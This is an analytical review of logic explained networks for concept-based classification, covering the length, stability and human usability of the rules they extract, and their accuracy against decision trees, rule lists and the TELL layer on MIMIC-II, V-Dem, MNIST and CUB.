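When different samples share a row, Barbiero and colleagues suggest **splitting a concept into finer ones**. Dividing "yellow forehead" at 0.87, for example, would separate scores of 0.55 and 1. But the blackbird network's threshold moves from 0.87 to 0.98 when the colour score falls from 1 to 0.6, so no single cut is exact. More cuts would come closer, but the table would grow quickly. Three concepts have eight combinations with two levels each and 64 with four, which leaves more rows empty and makes the formula longer. The new concepts are also harder to understand, because "forehead score between 0.5 and 0.87" describes the image network's confidence,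 which a birdwatcher can't check by looking at the bird.

To handle new combinations, software could compare each new sample with the stored table and report "not covered" instead of false when no row matches. This takes almost no extra work, but it leaves those samples without an explanation.

For two classes, one can remove the contradictions by extracting a single formula and using its negation for the other class. Negating the MIMIC-II rule for non-recovery gives

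recover ↔ (¬cancer ∧ ¬high age) ∨ (¬cancer ∧ normal IV)

Every patient now satisfies exactly one formula. The rule has four terms instead of three and no longer includes stroke or liver impairment. Starting from the recovery formula would have kept both and dropped age. The choice of starting formula should depend on which one matches the network better, because consistent formulas can both be wrong about the same patient.

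## How short and stable are the rules, and do people find them useful?

Barbiero and colleagues measure the length of a formula by its complexity, the number of terms it has in disjunctive normal form. Their main text counts the terms in the whole formula, but according to the caption of their results table, the figures are for each minterm. The count must cover the whole formula, because the formula for even digits has five minterms of ten concepts each and a reported complexity of 50, not 10. A "term" must therefore be a literal, meaning one appearance of a concept with or without a NOT. On CUB the two definitions mostly agree, because a typical bird rule is a single minterm. The first 27 rules in the published list are all single minterms, with an average of 3.8 literals.

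The table gives the average complexity for each method. The μ and ReLU figures come from Ciravegna and colleagues.

| Dataset | Entropy-based | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 3.50 | 66.60 | 57.70 | 20.60 | 15.80 | 39.50 |
| V-Dem | 3.10 | 30.20 | 145.70 | 5.40 | 9.10 | 18.40 |
| MNIST parity | 50.00 | 47.50 | 1,352.30 | 96.90 | 80.50 | 73.30 |
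| CUB | 3.74 | 45.92 | 8.87 | 15.96 | 14.65 | 60.57 |

The entropy-based network produces the shortest formulas on every dataset except MNIST, where the decision tree's are slightly shorter. On the intensive care data, its formulas are less than a quarter as long as the μ network's and about a nineteenth as long as the tree's.

### Trees and lists look worse in DNF

The comparison with the μ network is fair, but the gap to trees and rule lists is partly due to the format. The tree's printed formula for recovery begins with two branches that are identical except that one requires a normal first-day intravenous value and the other an abnormal one. Quine-McCluskey would merge these ten literals into four. A full five-level tree has 32 branches of five conditions, or 80 literals per class if the branches divide evenly between two classes, so a score of 66.60 suggests that nobody simplified the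 trees' formulas before counting. However, Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to five levels (30 on CUB) to keep their rules short, and without that limit the trees might have scored worse.

Rule lists suffer more from the conversion. Take an invented list:

1. If A and B, the patient recovers.
2. Otherwise, if C and D, the patient dies.
3. Otherwise, if E, the patient recovers.

The list has five conditions, but its third line applies only when the first two have failed, so a DNF formula for recovery has to include their negations. The formula has 14 literals in full and six after simplification. The number grows quickly with longer lists, which helps to explain the 1,352 literals on MNIST, but nobody would read a rule list as a DNF formula.

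One could instead count the conditions needed to justify a single decision. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) studies models that limit this number. In a k-DNF, each minterm has at most k literals. If a formula and its negation can both be written as k-DNFs, k conditions are always enough to show why an example is or isn't in the class. A decision tree with k levels has this property because each example follows a single branch of at most k conditions.

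By this measure, the five-level tree for MIMIC-II needs at most five conditions for any patient, and the entropy-based network's rule for non-recovery, cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal IV), needs at most two. The network's explanation is still shorter, but the comparison is 2 to 5 instead of 3.5 to 66.6. On MNIST the tree's explanation is shorter, because it needs at most five conditions and the network's formula needs all ten to establish that a digit is even.

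### Fifty literals where five would do

Because every MNIST image shows exactly one digit, the μ network's five-literal rule "not 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" is enough to identify the even digits. Quine-McCluskey can't reduce the 50-literal formula to this rule unless someone marks the impossible digit combinations as "don't care".

No shorter formula works, because one that mentions only four digits leaves out at least one even and one odd digit. All four of its concepts are false for both, so it has to give them the same answer. The extracted formula is therefore ten times as long as necessary.

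Barbiero and colleagues write that their method is the only one in their comparison to match the correct explanation, which they give as "zero ⊕ two ⊕ four ⊕ six ⊕ eight", where ⊕ is XOR. But the extracted formula has ten concepts, not five. The two formulas give the same result on real digits but differ if, for example, the image network detects both a 4 and a 9.

The MNIST rules may be long partly because of the settings. Barbiero and colleagues used the weakest entropy penalty of the four datasets (λ = 10⁻⁷) and a temperature of 5, which leaves a wide margin for concepts to pass the cut-off. They chose settings for accuracy, and a formula with ten concepts is just as accurate here as one with five. A stronger penalty might have removed half of the digits from the formula.

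The five-literal rule isn't typical of the μ network either. Ciravegna and colleagues present it among the best rules, and the network's MNIST formulas average 80.5 literals, more than the entropy-based network's.

### Retraining changes the rules

For V-Dem, the main experiment and the later test of different settings both include a run with τ = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵. The two runs used the same architecture and number of training rounds, and the network's accuracy was almost identical (94.5% and 94.9%). But the average complexity of the formulas was 3.10 in the first and 1.60 in the second. So chance alone, in the training or in how the data was split, can apparently halve or double the length of a formula.

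To measure consistency, Barbiero and colleagues extract a formula from each of five cross-validation runs and count how often the same concepts appear across them. They give no equation, but the natural one is the share of runs in which a concept appears, averaged over all concepts that appear at least once.

Suppose each of five runs gives a formula with three concepts. Stroke appears in all five, cancer in four, and six other concepts appear once each. The eight concepts appear 15 times in total, so the average concept appears in 1.875 of the five runs, and the consistency is 37.5%. The lowest possible score is 20%, when each concept appears in only one run.

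| Dataset | Entropy-based | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 28.75% | 40.49% | 30.48% | 27.62% | 71.43% | 53.75% |
| V-Dem | 46.25% | 72.00% | 73.33% | 38.00% | 41.67% | 64.62% |
| MNIST parity | 100% | 41.67% | 100% | 96.00% | 100% | 100% |
| CUB | 35.52% | 21.47% | 42.86% | 41.43% | 76.92% | 44.17% |

Counted this way, the score equals the average number of concepts in a formula divided by the number of different concepts across all the runs (3/8 in the example). Dividing the average formula length by the score therefore estimates how many different concepts a user would see if the entropy-based network were trained five times. The estimate is about seven on V-Dem, eleven for a bird species and twelve on MIMIC-II, although each formula has only three or four. Picking three or four of the 90 MIMIC-II concepts at random in each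 run would give a score of about 22%, so the network's 28.75% is not much better than chance, even though any two of the five training sets share roughly three quarters of their patients.

The perfect score on MNIST means little because the layer kept all ten digits every time, and a method that never leaves anything out will always be consistent. Barbiero and colleagues' description of their network as a close second to Bayesian rule lists depends on MNIST. On the other three datasets, the rule lists average 49%, decision trees 45% and the entropy-based network 37%.

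The score also seems to ignore whether a concept has a NOT in front of it. This matters, as two rules from μ networks on the intensive care data show. The first comes from a network trained on the true outcomes:

death ↔ stroke ∧ high age ∧ ¬atrial fibrillation

The second comes from a network trained to imitate another classifier:

death ↔ stroke ∧ atrial fibrillation ∧ ¬high SAPS-I ∧ ¬normal weight

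SAPS-I scores the severity of a patient's illness. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, rules out death in the first formula but is required for it in the second. Counting shared concepts would treat its presence in both formulas as agreement.

### Four rules for one albatross

The same thing happens with birds. These are rules for the black-footed albatross from four kinds of logic explained network:

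| Network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based | bill about as long as head ∧ solid wing pattern ∧ ¬grey upper tail ∧ ¬white belly ∧ ¬rounded wings ∧ ¬black bill |
| μ | hooked seabird bill ∧ medium size ∧ solid wing pattern ∧ ¬black wing ∧ ¬white underparts ∧ ¬grey upper tail ∧ ¬white breast ∧ ¬white throat ∧ ¬solid tail pattern ∧ ¬white crown |
| ReLU | medium size ∧ ¬all-purpose bill ∧ ¬black bill ∧ ¬multicoloured wing |
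| ψ | hooked seabird bill ∧ solid tail pattern ∧ ¬white underparts ∧ (¬white breast ∨ ¬grey wing) |

No concept appears in all four rules. The entropy-based rule shares two concepts with the μ network's rule, one with the ReLU network's and none with the ψ network's. The μ rule forbids a solid tail pattern and the ψ rule requires one, so no bird can satisfy both. Every photograph of the species has the same concept labels, so at least one of these two rules contradicts the species' labels.

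Most of the variety arises simply because a great many short rules work. There are about 1.9 billion ways to choose six of the 108 concepts. If each concept were true for half of the species, independently of the others, a given choice of six would separate the albatross from all 199 other species about 4% of the time. That would give more than 80 million correct six-concept rules. Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split, so the true number could be very different, though surely more than one.

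The entropy penalty probably makes the choice among similar concepts more arbitrary. White breast, white belly and white underparts are close to interchangeable, and the penalty raises the weight of whichever concept is already ahead and lowers the others. A small difference in the starting weights can then decide which of the three ends up in the formula. The μ rule keeps both white underparts and white breast, which makes it longer but leaves less to choose between from one run to the next. This fits the scores on CUB, where the μ network's formulas are about four times as long as the entropy-based network's and twice as consistent. To some extent, then, the entropy-based network trades stability for shorter formulas.

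On V-Dem the rules have more in common. The concepts "elected officials" and "free and fair elections" both appear in the electoral democracy rules of the entropy-based, μ and ReLU networks and the Bayesian rule list. The μ network and the rule list produce the same five-concept rule. The ψ network's rule instead uses freedom of association and equal access to power. The V-Dem concepts are close to the definition of the class, so there are fewer good alternative rules.

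An unstable formula can still faithfully describe the network it came from. If a hospital keeps using one trained network, the formulas that other training runs might have produced are irrelevant to how that network works. They matter if someone reads the formula as medical knowledge. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that extracting formulas from networks may lead to scientific discoveries, but a concept that disappears on retraining is weak evidence for a discovery. It would be sensible to train the network several times and report how often each concept appears and whether it is negated. A doctor would learn far more from knowing that "no stroke" appeared in all five runs than from seeing a single formula.

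### Can people handle nine terms?

In their chart of complexity against error, Barbiero and colleagues draw a vertical line at about nine terms, which they call the most that laypeople can handle. They cite three papers on working memory for this limit. In the oldest, from 1956, George Miller gives the capacity as "seven, plus or minus two", or at most nine. In the second, from 2001, Nelson Cowan revises the number to four. Ciravegna and colleagues cite the same three papers to justify giving each neuron of a ψ network between two and nine inputs.

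Lowering the limit from nine to four would change some of the results. The entropy-based network's averages on MIMIC-II, V-Dem and CUB would still pass narrowly, but its six-concept albatross rule would fail. The rule list on CUB (8.87) and the ψ network on V-Dem (5.40) would also fail.

It isn't clear that either number applies. Memory span is how much people can hold in mind once the material is gone, and someone reading a formula usually has it in front of them. People also group things, so that five negated odd digits become the single idea "not odd". But a formula with six literals may be hard to follow if it mixes ANDs, ORs and NOTs. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which tested people on rules in this form, lists several things besides length that could make the rules harder, including how terms interact, how often they repeat, and whether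 they stand for intermediate concepts. The complexity measure used by Barbiero and colleagues covers few of these.

The best recent evidence comes from *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Some participants were given a small decision tree as an explanation, some a list of weights to multiply and add, and some a mixture. They could see the explanation in some trials but not in others. Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of cases.

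| Explanation | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, hidden | Wine, visible | Wine, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.7% | 63.9% | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. The rules clearly helped while people could see them, but much of the benefit disappeared when they couldn't. People with weights did about equally well either way, and on wine they did better from memory than people with rules (72.3%). With the explanations visible, people with rules did better on mushrooms, 78.7% to 65.6%. So memory limits the use of rules, but showing the formula on screen removes much of the problem.

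Rawshan and colleagues also varied the length. The trees had two or three levels, which in DNF means up to about four or twelve literals per class, so they fell on either side of the nine-term limit. The difference had no significant effect on performance, which gives no support to a sharp limit at nine. But some of the groups may have had little more than 20 people, so the result doesn't prove that length is harmless. A participant only has to follow one branch of two or three conditions, which again suggests that the number of conditions per decision matters more than the total.

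In a second task, people had to change one attribute so that the network's answer would change. On wine, those who had worked with rules succeeded in 26.8% of trials, and those who had worked with weights succeeded in 43.6%. On mushrooms there was no significant difference. The wine result is a little surprising, because a rule gives the exact thresholds to cross. But the network's answer may not change at the threshold in the rule, and people with rules tended to make small changes. A doctor who reads a formula as advice on what to change could have the same problem.

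Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension test and never took part, so nearly half of the volunteers had trouble with the interface or with explanations of two or three levels. The published scores cover only the volunteers who passed.

### Short rules can still mislead

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), participants found longer rules more plausible than shorter ones on two datasets. One suspected reason was that they misread "and" as "or", as in "students and pensioners pay half", where belonging to either group is enough. In a logical rule, "and" means that every condition must hold. The study checked for this misreading with questions that used mutually exclusive conditions, and on a mushroom dataset it did not fully explain the preference. A reader could make the same mistake with the flycatcher rule "grey belly and white belly", taking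 it to cover birds with either colour.

The form of a rule can matter even when its content doesn't change. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gave people the same model either as a DNF formula or as a scoring rule, which adds up points. Those with the scoring rule relied on the model more and made more serious errors. When the points were no longer whole numbers, people behaved much like those with the DNF formula. Perhaps a little difficulty makes people check the model's answer. If so, the explanation that is shortest and easiest to read may not be the safest. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested a wider range of equivalent logical forms, with examples from highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game. Such a comparison would take little work for logic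 explained networks, because software can rewrite a formula in another form without retraining the network.

Opinions of rules differ as well. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but 12 found them hard to understand, often because the rules came without any reasoning. A formula from an entropy-based network also lacks this reasoning. It lists "no stroke" as a condition for recovery but gives no medical reason.

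Readers may fill that gap themselves. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 101 people with a logistic regression and 99 with a decision tree. The explanation answered some of the questions and left others open. The danger is that people who understand what an explanation states will also draw conclusions about what it doesn't. For example, the intensive care rule for non-recovery doesn't mention stroke, so a reader might easily conclude that stroke doesn't matter. But the network may still use it, and the next training run may put it back in the formula.

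## How much accuracy is lost compared with an unconstrained head?

A hospital could predict with an entropy-based network and read the formula as an explanation, in which case any loss of accuracy comes from the entropy layer. Or it could discard the network and predict with the formula, in which case extracting the formula may reduce accuracy further. Barbiero and colleagues published scores for both the networks and the formulas, but they measured the networks by accuracy and the formulas by F1, so subtracting one score from another can measure only the loss from the entropy layer.

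### The network with and without the entropy layer

The table gives the percentage of test samples that each model classified correctly, with standard errors. The random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each answer, takes the concepts as input.

| Dataset | Entropy-based | Plain neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 ± 1.35 | 77.81 ± 2.45 | 78.88 ± 2.25 |
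| V-Dem | 94.51 ± 0.48 | 94.53 ± 1.17 | 93.08 ± 0.44 |
| MNIST parity | 99.81 ± 0.02 | 99.72 ± 0.03 | 99.96 ± 0.01 |
| CUB | 92.95 ± 0.20 | 93.10 ± 0.51 | 91.88 ± 0.36 |

The entropy-based network is slightly more accurate than the plain one on MIMIC-II and MNIST and slightly less accurate on V-Dem and CUB. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the constraint has only a minor effect on accuracy.

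The averages support that, but the standard errors leave room for a real loss on the intensive care data. If the two models' scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which comes to 2.8 points on MIMIC-II. Two standard errors either side of the observed difference cover everything from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 6.8. On V-Dem the range is about 2.5 points in either direction, and on CUB it runs from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 0.9.

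These ranges may be too wide. If both models used the same folds, comparing them fold by fold would probably narrow the ranges, but the published table has only averages. The overlap with Ciravegna and colleagues' ψ scores also makes it possible that the ± figures are really standard deviations over five folds, in which case the ranges should be less than half as wide.

### Pixels or concepts

On MIMIC-II and V-Dem, the plain network is the same network with an ordinary first layer. That is the right comparison. On MNIST and CUB, the plain network goes straight from pixels to classes and has no concepts at all, so its score also reflects the effect of having a concept bottleneck:

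pixels − entropy = (pixels − plain head) + (plain head − entropy)

Each word stands for a model's accuracy, and "plain head" means an ordinary network that receives the same concept scores as the entropy-based one. Only the second bracket is the accuracy lost by using the entropy layer.

On CUB the two bracketed differences add up to a loss of 0.15 points, but both could be large if they have opposite signs. Concept labels give the image network far more to learn from than species names alone. If this extra information made a plain head 3 points more accurate than the pixel network, the entropy layer would be losing 3.15 points. If the bottleneck instead lost 2 points, the entropy layer would be gaining 1.85. Training a plain head on the stored concept scores would measure each difference and take very little computing time.

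The random forest is a partial substitute for an unconstrained head, since it uses concepts on every dataset. On CUB, the entropy-based network beats the forest, a strong classifier of a different kind, by about a point. On MNIST, the forest gets about 4 digits in 10,000 wrong and the entropy-based network about 19. If both received the same concept scores, those scores contained enough information to avoid most of the network's errors. This is the clearest loss in the table, though it seems too small to matter.

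The CUB scores are also surprisingly high. Barbiero and colleagues trained a small image network, a ResNet10, from scratch on fewer than 12,000 photographs and reached about 93%. Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to concept scores, also with one attribute profile per species, and reached 69.0%. Different image networks and data splits could explain some of the gap. The image network may also have been trained on photographs later used to test the label head, which cross-validating only the head would not prevent. The pixel network's 93.10% would need a similar explanation. This would be the first thing to check in a rerun, because unrealistically clean concept scores make a label head look better.

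### Is there much accuracy to lose?

The six models that Barbiero and colleagues compared on MIMIC-II have accuracies between 76.40% and 79.05%. The decision tree's scores give a rough estimate of the accuracy from always guessing the more common outcome.

The tree predicts with its rule, so its accuracy (77.53%) and its explanation accuracy (69.15%) score the same predictions. Let a be the share of all patients who have the commoner outcome and whom the tree gets right, d the same share for the rarer outcome, and e the share it gets wrong. The average of the two F1 scores is then

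½ [2a/(2a + e) + 2d/(2d + e)]

With e = 0.2247, an average of 0.6915 requires a to be about 0.65 and d about 0.13. The commoner outcome therefore accounts for somewhere between 65% and 87% of patients, depending on which of them the tree gets wrong. If its errors divide evenly, the figure is 76%. (This treats averages over folds as if they came from a single test, so it is only approximate.)

Always predicting the more common outcome might thus be right about 76% of the time, only three points below the best model in the comparison. If so, the 90 concepts hold little information about who recovers, at least in a form that any of these models can use. A constrained network can easily match an unconstrained one when the inputs contain so little usable information.

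The other datasets are easy for different reasons. Parity is easy to determine once the digit is known, the V-Dem indices are close to the definition of the class, and CUB's fixed species profiles let a few attributes identify a bird. A preference for few concepts would probably reduce accuracy when a class depends on many weak signs at once, but none of these datasets is an obvious example.

In an invented example of such a class, a patient is at high risk if at least five of nine signs are present, and each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the others. An ordinary network can learn this perfectly by giving the nine signs equal weight. The best rule that uses only three signs, "at least two of the three", is right for 71.5% of patients.

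The entropy layer could also keep all nine signs without losing accuracy, since it has no upper limit on how many it keeps. But the exact formula in disjunctive normal form would need 126 minterms of five literals each, or 630 literals in total. The user would have to choose between an unreadable formula and a much less accurate model. Hospital severity scores often add up points in roughly this way, so the case is plausible.

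The V-Dem test of different λ values doesn't show where a trade-off between accuracy and shorter formulas would begin. Even at the strongest setting, λ = 10⁻³, the penalty could add at most 0.009 to the loss, about a tenth of the likely cross-entropy. Finding that point would require raising λ until accuracy clearly fell.

### Comparison with trees, rule lists and the ψ network

The case for a logic explained network rests on its being more accurate than models that are rules already. These are the accuracies of the models themselves:

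| Dataset | Entropy-based | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 | 77.53 | 76.40 | 77.19 |
| V-Dem | 94.51 | 85.61 | 91.23 | 89.77 |
| MNIST parity | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.80 | 99.79 |
| CUB | 92.95 | 81.62 | 90.79 | 91.92 |

The entropy-based network has the highest accuracy on every dataset. It leads the tree by 8.9 points on V-Dem and 11.3 on CUB, far more than the two models' standard errors (at most 1.2 points). It leads the rule list by two to three points on those datasets. On MIMIC-II and MNIST, the four models are nearly tied.

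In Barbiero and colleagues' results, the ψ network is more accurate than the decision tree on three datasets and trails it by a third of a point on the fourth, although they write that the network's constraints make decision trees the more attractive choice. The ψ network's weakness is that its extracted formula often gives different predictions from the network itself.

The comparison with the rule learners limits trees to five levels, or 30 on CUB. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare models that people can read, but it means that the V-Dem result doesn't show how accurate a deeper tree could be. The random forest, which consists of trees, reaches 93.08% on the same concepts. Voting accounts for some of its advantage over the single tree, and deeper trees may account for some as well.

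The depth limit is a less likely explanation on CUB, because 30 levels are plenty for 200 species. The tree may lose accuracy there because a single wrong concept score sends a bird down the wrong branch. If identifying a species took eight tests, each with an independent 2.5% chance of error (a made-up figure), all eight would be right 82% of the time, about the tree's accuracy. In a neural network, the correct scores can outweigh a wrong one.

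The rule lists had a different disadvantage, because Barbiero and colleagues searched a grid of settings for their own network but did not tune the rule lists. Tuning might not have closed the three-point gap on V-Dem, but the network's published lead is probably somewhat too large.

### Predicting with the formula alone

Anyone who wants a rule that fully determines each prediction, as a decision tree's rules do, has to use the formula by itself and should compare the formula's score with the tree's.

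| Dataset | Network accuracy | Explanation accuracy (F1) | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 | 66.93 | 12.12 |
| V-Dem | 94.51 | 89.88 | 4.63 |
| MNIST parity | 99.81 | 99.62 | 0.19 |
| CUB | 92.95 | 95.24 | −2.29 |

The last column is not a reliable measure of lost accuracy. On CUB it implies that the formulas are more accurate than the network. For the decision tree, the same subtraction gives a gain of 7.7 points on CUB and a loss of 8.4 points on MIMIC-II, even though it compares the tree with itself.

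Accuracy counts every case equally, while an average of F1 scores gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Suppose that 75 of 100 hypothetical patients recover, and a formula correctly identifies 68 of those 75 and 10 of the 25 who die. Its accuracy is 78%, but its F1 score is 136/158, or 86%, for recovery and 20/42, or 48%, for death. The average of the two scores is 67%, almost exactly the figure for the entropy-based network's formulas on MIMIC-II. Those formulas could therefore be nearly as accurate as the network, despite an apparent loss of twelve points.

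When there are two classes and the formula for one is the negation of the formula for the other, each class's F1 is 2x/(2x + e), where x is the number of examples correctly assigned to that class and e is the total number of errors. This expression rises more and more slowly as x grows, so the average F1 equals the formulas' accuracy when x is the same for both classes and is lower otherwise. In that case, subtracting the average F1 from the network's accuracy overstates the loss. The entropy-based network's formulas for two classes aren't always opposites, so this is only a guide.

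The MNIST classes are nearly equal in size, so the subtraction is approximately correct. Replacing the network with its formulas roughly doubles the errors, from 19 to 38 per 10,000 images.

The comparison on V-Dem needs more assumptions. Suppose that the formula's accuracy is 89.88% and that its fidelity of 90.90% is the share of cases where it agrees with the network. With two classes, whenever the formula and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 100 cases, the formula would then correct about 2.2 of the network's mistakes and introduce 6.9 new ones, so its predictions would be less accurate overall.

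The formulas compare less favorably with the rule learners than the network does. Barbiero and colleagues describe the formulas as almost as accurate as the rules from trees and rule lists, and much shorter. The formulas score lower than the tree's rules on MIMIC-II (66.93% to 69.15%) but higher on CUB (95.24% to 89.36%). They must also score higher on V-Dem, because the tree's average F1 there can't exceed its accuracy of 85.61%.

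Barbiero and colleagues also state that their formulas are always "non-dominated", meaning that no competing method gives rules that are both shorter and more accurate. On three datasets this is true simply because their formulas are the shortest, regardless of accuracy. On MNIST the claim appears to be false, though by small margins. The tree's rules average 47.5 literals, compared with 50 for the network's. Since the tree predicts with its rules and the classes are balanced, the rules' F1 score should be about 99.75%, compared with 99.62% for the network's.

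### What the F1 scores average

Barbiero and colleagues define explanation accuracy as the average F1 score of the class formulas. The definition doesn't specify how they score a single formula, and on CUB that choice changes the result substantially.

One can use the F1 score for "in the species" alone, or average it with a second F1 score for "not in the species". LING 582's course page *Evaluation* (2025) calls the unweighted average the macro F1 score. The PyTorch Explain documentation doesn't make clear which option applies, because it calls the score only "accuracy", as do Barbiero and colleagues in their paper on the library.

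A formula that is never true gets an F1 score of 0 for "in the species", because it misses every photograph of the bird. But if the species makes up one photograph in 200, the formula is right about the other 199, so its F1 score for "not in the species" is 398/399, or 99.7%. If the calculation averages the two scores, this useless formula gets about 50%.

The scores for decision trees on CUB fit the averaged version much better, as the comparison of their accuracy and explanation accuracy showed. If that is how the calculation works, the score for "not in the species" is always close to 100%, and one can recover the score for "in the species" by doubling the published figure and subtracting 100:

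| Method | Published score on CUB | Implied F1 for "in the species" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 95.24 | about 90 |
| μ | 93.69 | about 87 |
| Decision tree | 89.36 | about 79 |

On this reading, the differences between methods double, and the odd result that the formulas beat their own network disappears. The species in CUB have similar numbers of images, so the implied 90% is roughly comparable with the network's accuracy of 92.95%, and the formulas lose two or three points instead of gaining two.

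In a two-class problem with opposite formulas, both ways of averaging give the same result because "not in the class" means the other class. The uncertainty therefore affects CUB far more than the other datasets.

### Training and extraction time

Barbiero and colleagues measured how long it took to train each model and extract its formulas. Decision trees were the fastest, followed by the entropy-based network. Bayesian rule lists took between ten and a thousand times as long as the network, depending on the dataset.

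The measured time covers only the step from concepts to classes. It excludes training the image network and labelling the concepts, which may well take the most time. It also excludes the search for settings. A user who tries 20 combinations of τ and λ has to train the network 20 times, whereas the rule lists ran with one configuration. Even so, the network's speed is useful because it lets a user retrain the model many times to see which concepts keep coming back, which would be very slow with a method that needs hours for each run.

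### Later comparisons

Some later papers compare newer designs with logic explained networks, though not always with the entropy-based version. *LogicCBMs* (2025) introduces a concept bottleneck model with a layer of logic operations and includes a ψ network, another type of logic explained network, "for completeness of comparison". The new model reached 64% accuracy and the ψ network reached 51%.

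The 13-point gap was measured for the ψ network and may not hold for other logic explained networks. The entropy-based network was more accurate than the ψ network on all four of the 2021 datasets, by almost five points on V-Dem, so it might have closed part of the gap. Adding that lead to the 51% would not give a reliable estimate, because the lead varies widely between datasets. The result does suggest that the ψ network's accuracy can fall well behind on some tasks, which was hard to predict from its 91.92% on CUB in 2021.

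In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped design the entropy-based network, argue that existing concept bottleneck models usually restrict the label head to a single expression of a form chosen in advance, and that this limits accuracy. Their framework allows more than one expression.

That criticism applies more naturally to the extracted formula than to the entropy-based network. After its first layer, the network is an ordinary neural network and can combine the concepts in almost any way, including the weighted sum in the nine-sign example. But the formula must express the same decision with ANDs, ORs and NOTs over rounded scores. For a class like the nine-sign one, a short weighted sum would be more accurate than a short logical formula and easier to read than the full formula, which has 630 literals.

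## What changes when the head itself computes logic?

The formula extracted from an entropy-based network summarizes how the network behaved on past samples, so it may disagree with the network on a new one. Some designers prevent this by restricting the label head so that its weights translate directly into a formula. Others leave the network as it is and use a constraint solver to prove that an explanation holds.

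### Rules from sums of weights

Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, propose a layer called TELL, in which no weight can be negative. For one class, it computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

The x values are the concepts, b is the bias and σ is the sigmoid. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum inside it is above zero, so the class is on when the weights of the true concepts add up to more than −b.

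Suppose there are three concepts with weights 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the bias is −2.5. The true concepts then need a total weight above 2.5:

| True concepts | Total weight | Class |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | on |
| x₂ | 1.5 | off |
| x₃ | 1.5 | off |
| x₂ and x₃ | 3 | on |

The formula is x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). It has one term for each minimal set of concepts, meaning a set that is no longer sufficient if any concept is removed. Combinations such as x₁ with x₂ need no term of their own, because an extra true concept can never lower the total. Finding the minimal sets doesn't require running data through the layer.

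The idea comes from a textbook example in which a single neuron with a step function acts as an AND or OR gate. As AIhub's *TELL* (2025) explains, a step function is hard to train by gradient descent, so TELL uses a sigmoid instead. The weights must also stay non-negative. Cutting negative values off at zero would leave them stuck there because their gradient would be zero, so Ragno and colleagues build each weight from a gate between 0 and 1, which selects the concept, and a positive scale shared by the whole class. An L1 penalty on the gates favours short rules.

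The layer also receives 1 − x for every input x, so that the absence of a concept can count towards a class. This allows NOT in the formula, but it doesn't let the layer compute anything a plain linear classifier couldn't. A weight v on 1 − x contributes v − vx, which is the same as adding a weight of −v on x and shifting the bias by v. A single TELL layer therefore can't compute XOR, the demonstration problem for the entropy-based network. Stacked layers can, and the lower layer's formulas can be substituted into the upper layer's. But the lower layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1, while the proof that the rule is exact assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

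That assumption also matters for a single layer. If x₁ has a score of 0.8 and the other two concepts have scores of 0, the total is 2.4 and the class is off, but the formula rounds x₁ to true and turns the class on. To reduce such cases, Ragno and colleagues add a step that learns a threshold for each input and pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The learned thresholds also let a rule contain a condition such as "x₂ > 0.2".

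Exactness also requires judging each class by itself. With 200 species, the model predicts the one with the highest output, but several formulas may be true at once. Ragno and colleagues report 100% fidelity on all four datasets when they compare each formula with the output for its class, and somewhat less when they compare the formulas with the model's final prediction. On the datasets with graded scores, the 100% was measured, and the proof doesn't guarantee it for new data.

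### How long the search takes

To find the minimal sets, one can sort the weights from largest to smallest and add concepts in that order until the total passes −b. The last concept added then has the smallest weight in the set. Dropping any other would lower the total by at least as much, so the set must be minimal. (The published pseudocode doesn't restrict the search to smaller weights. Followed literally, it would also return x₂ ∧ x₁ in the example, which is redundant but harmless.)

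The number of minimal sets can still grow very large. TELL can represent the nine-sign risk score exactly with nine weights of 1 and a bias of −4.5, but the formula still has 630 literals. With 20 equally weighted concepts and a threshold of 10, there are 184,756 sets, and with 30 concepts and a threshold of 15, there are about 155 million. A better search algorithm would not help, because writing the formula down would itself take too long. Ragno and colleagues deal with this by pruning the smallest weights partway through training and then training the rest further.

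In practice the search was manageable. On 768 visual features from a bird classifier, extraction took 59 seconds for TELL and 36 seconds for the entropy-based network.

### TELL against the logic explained networks

Ragno and colleagues retrained the older networks 15 times each and defined fidelity as the F1 score between the formulas and the model's predictions. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in percent:

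| Dataset | TELL | Entropy-based | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.28 / 96.15 | 78.89 / 71.47 | 79.16 / 91.15 |
| V-Dem | 92.50 / 97.56 | 90.28 / 87.44 | 91.82 / 97.49 |
| MNIST parity | 99.85 / 99.98 | 99.84 / 41.03 | 99.90 / 99.90 |
| CUB | 92.39 / 97.99 | 92.57 / 97.56 | 92.65 / 94.80 |

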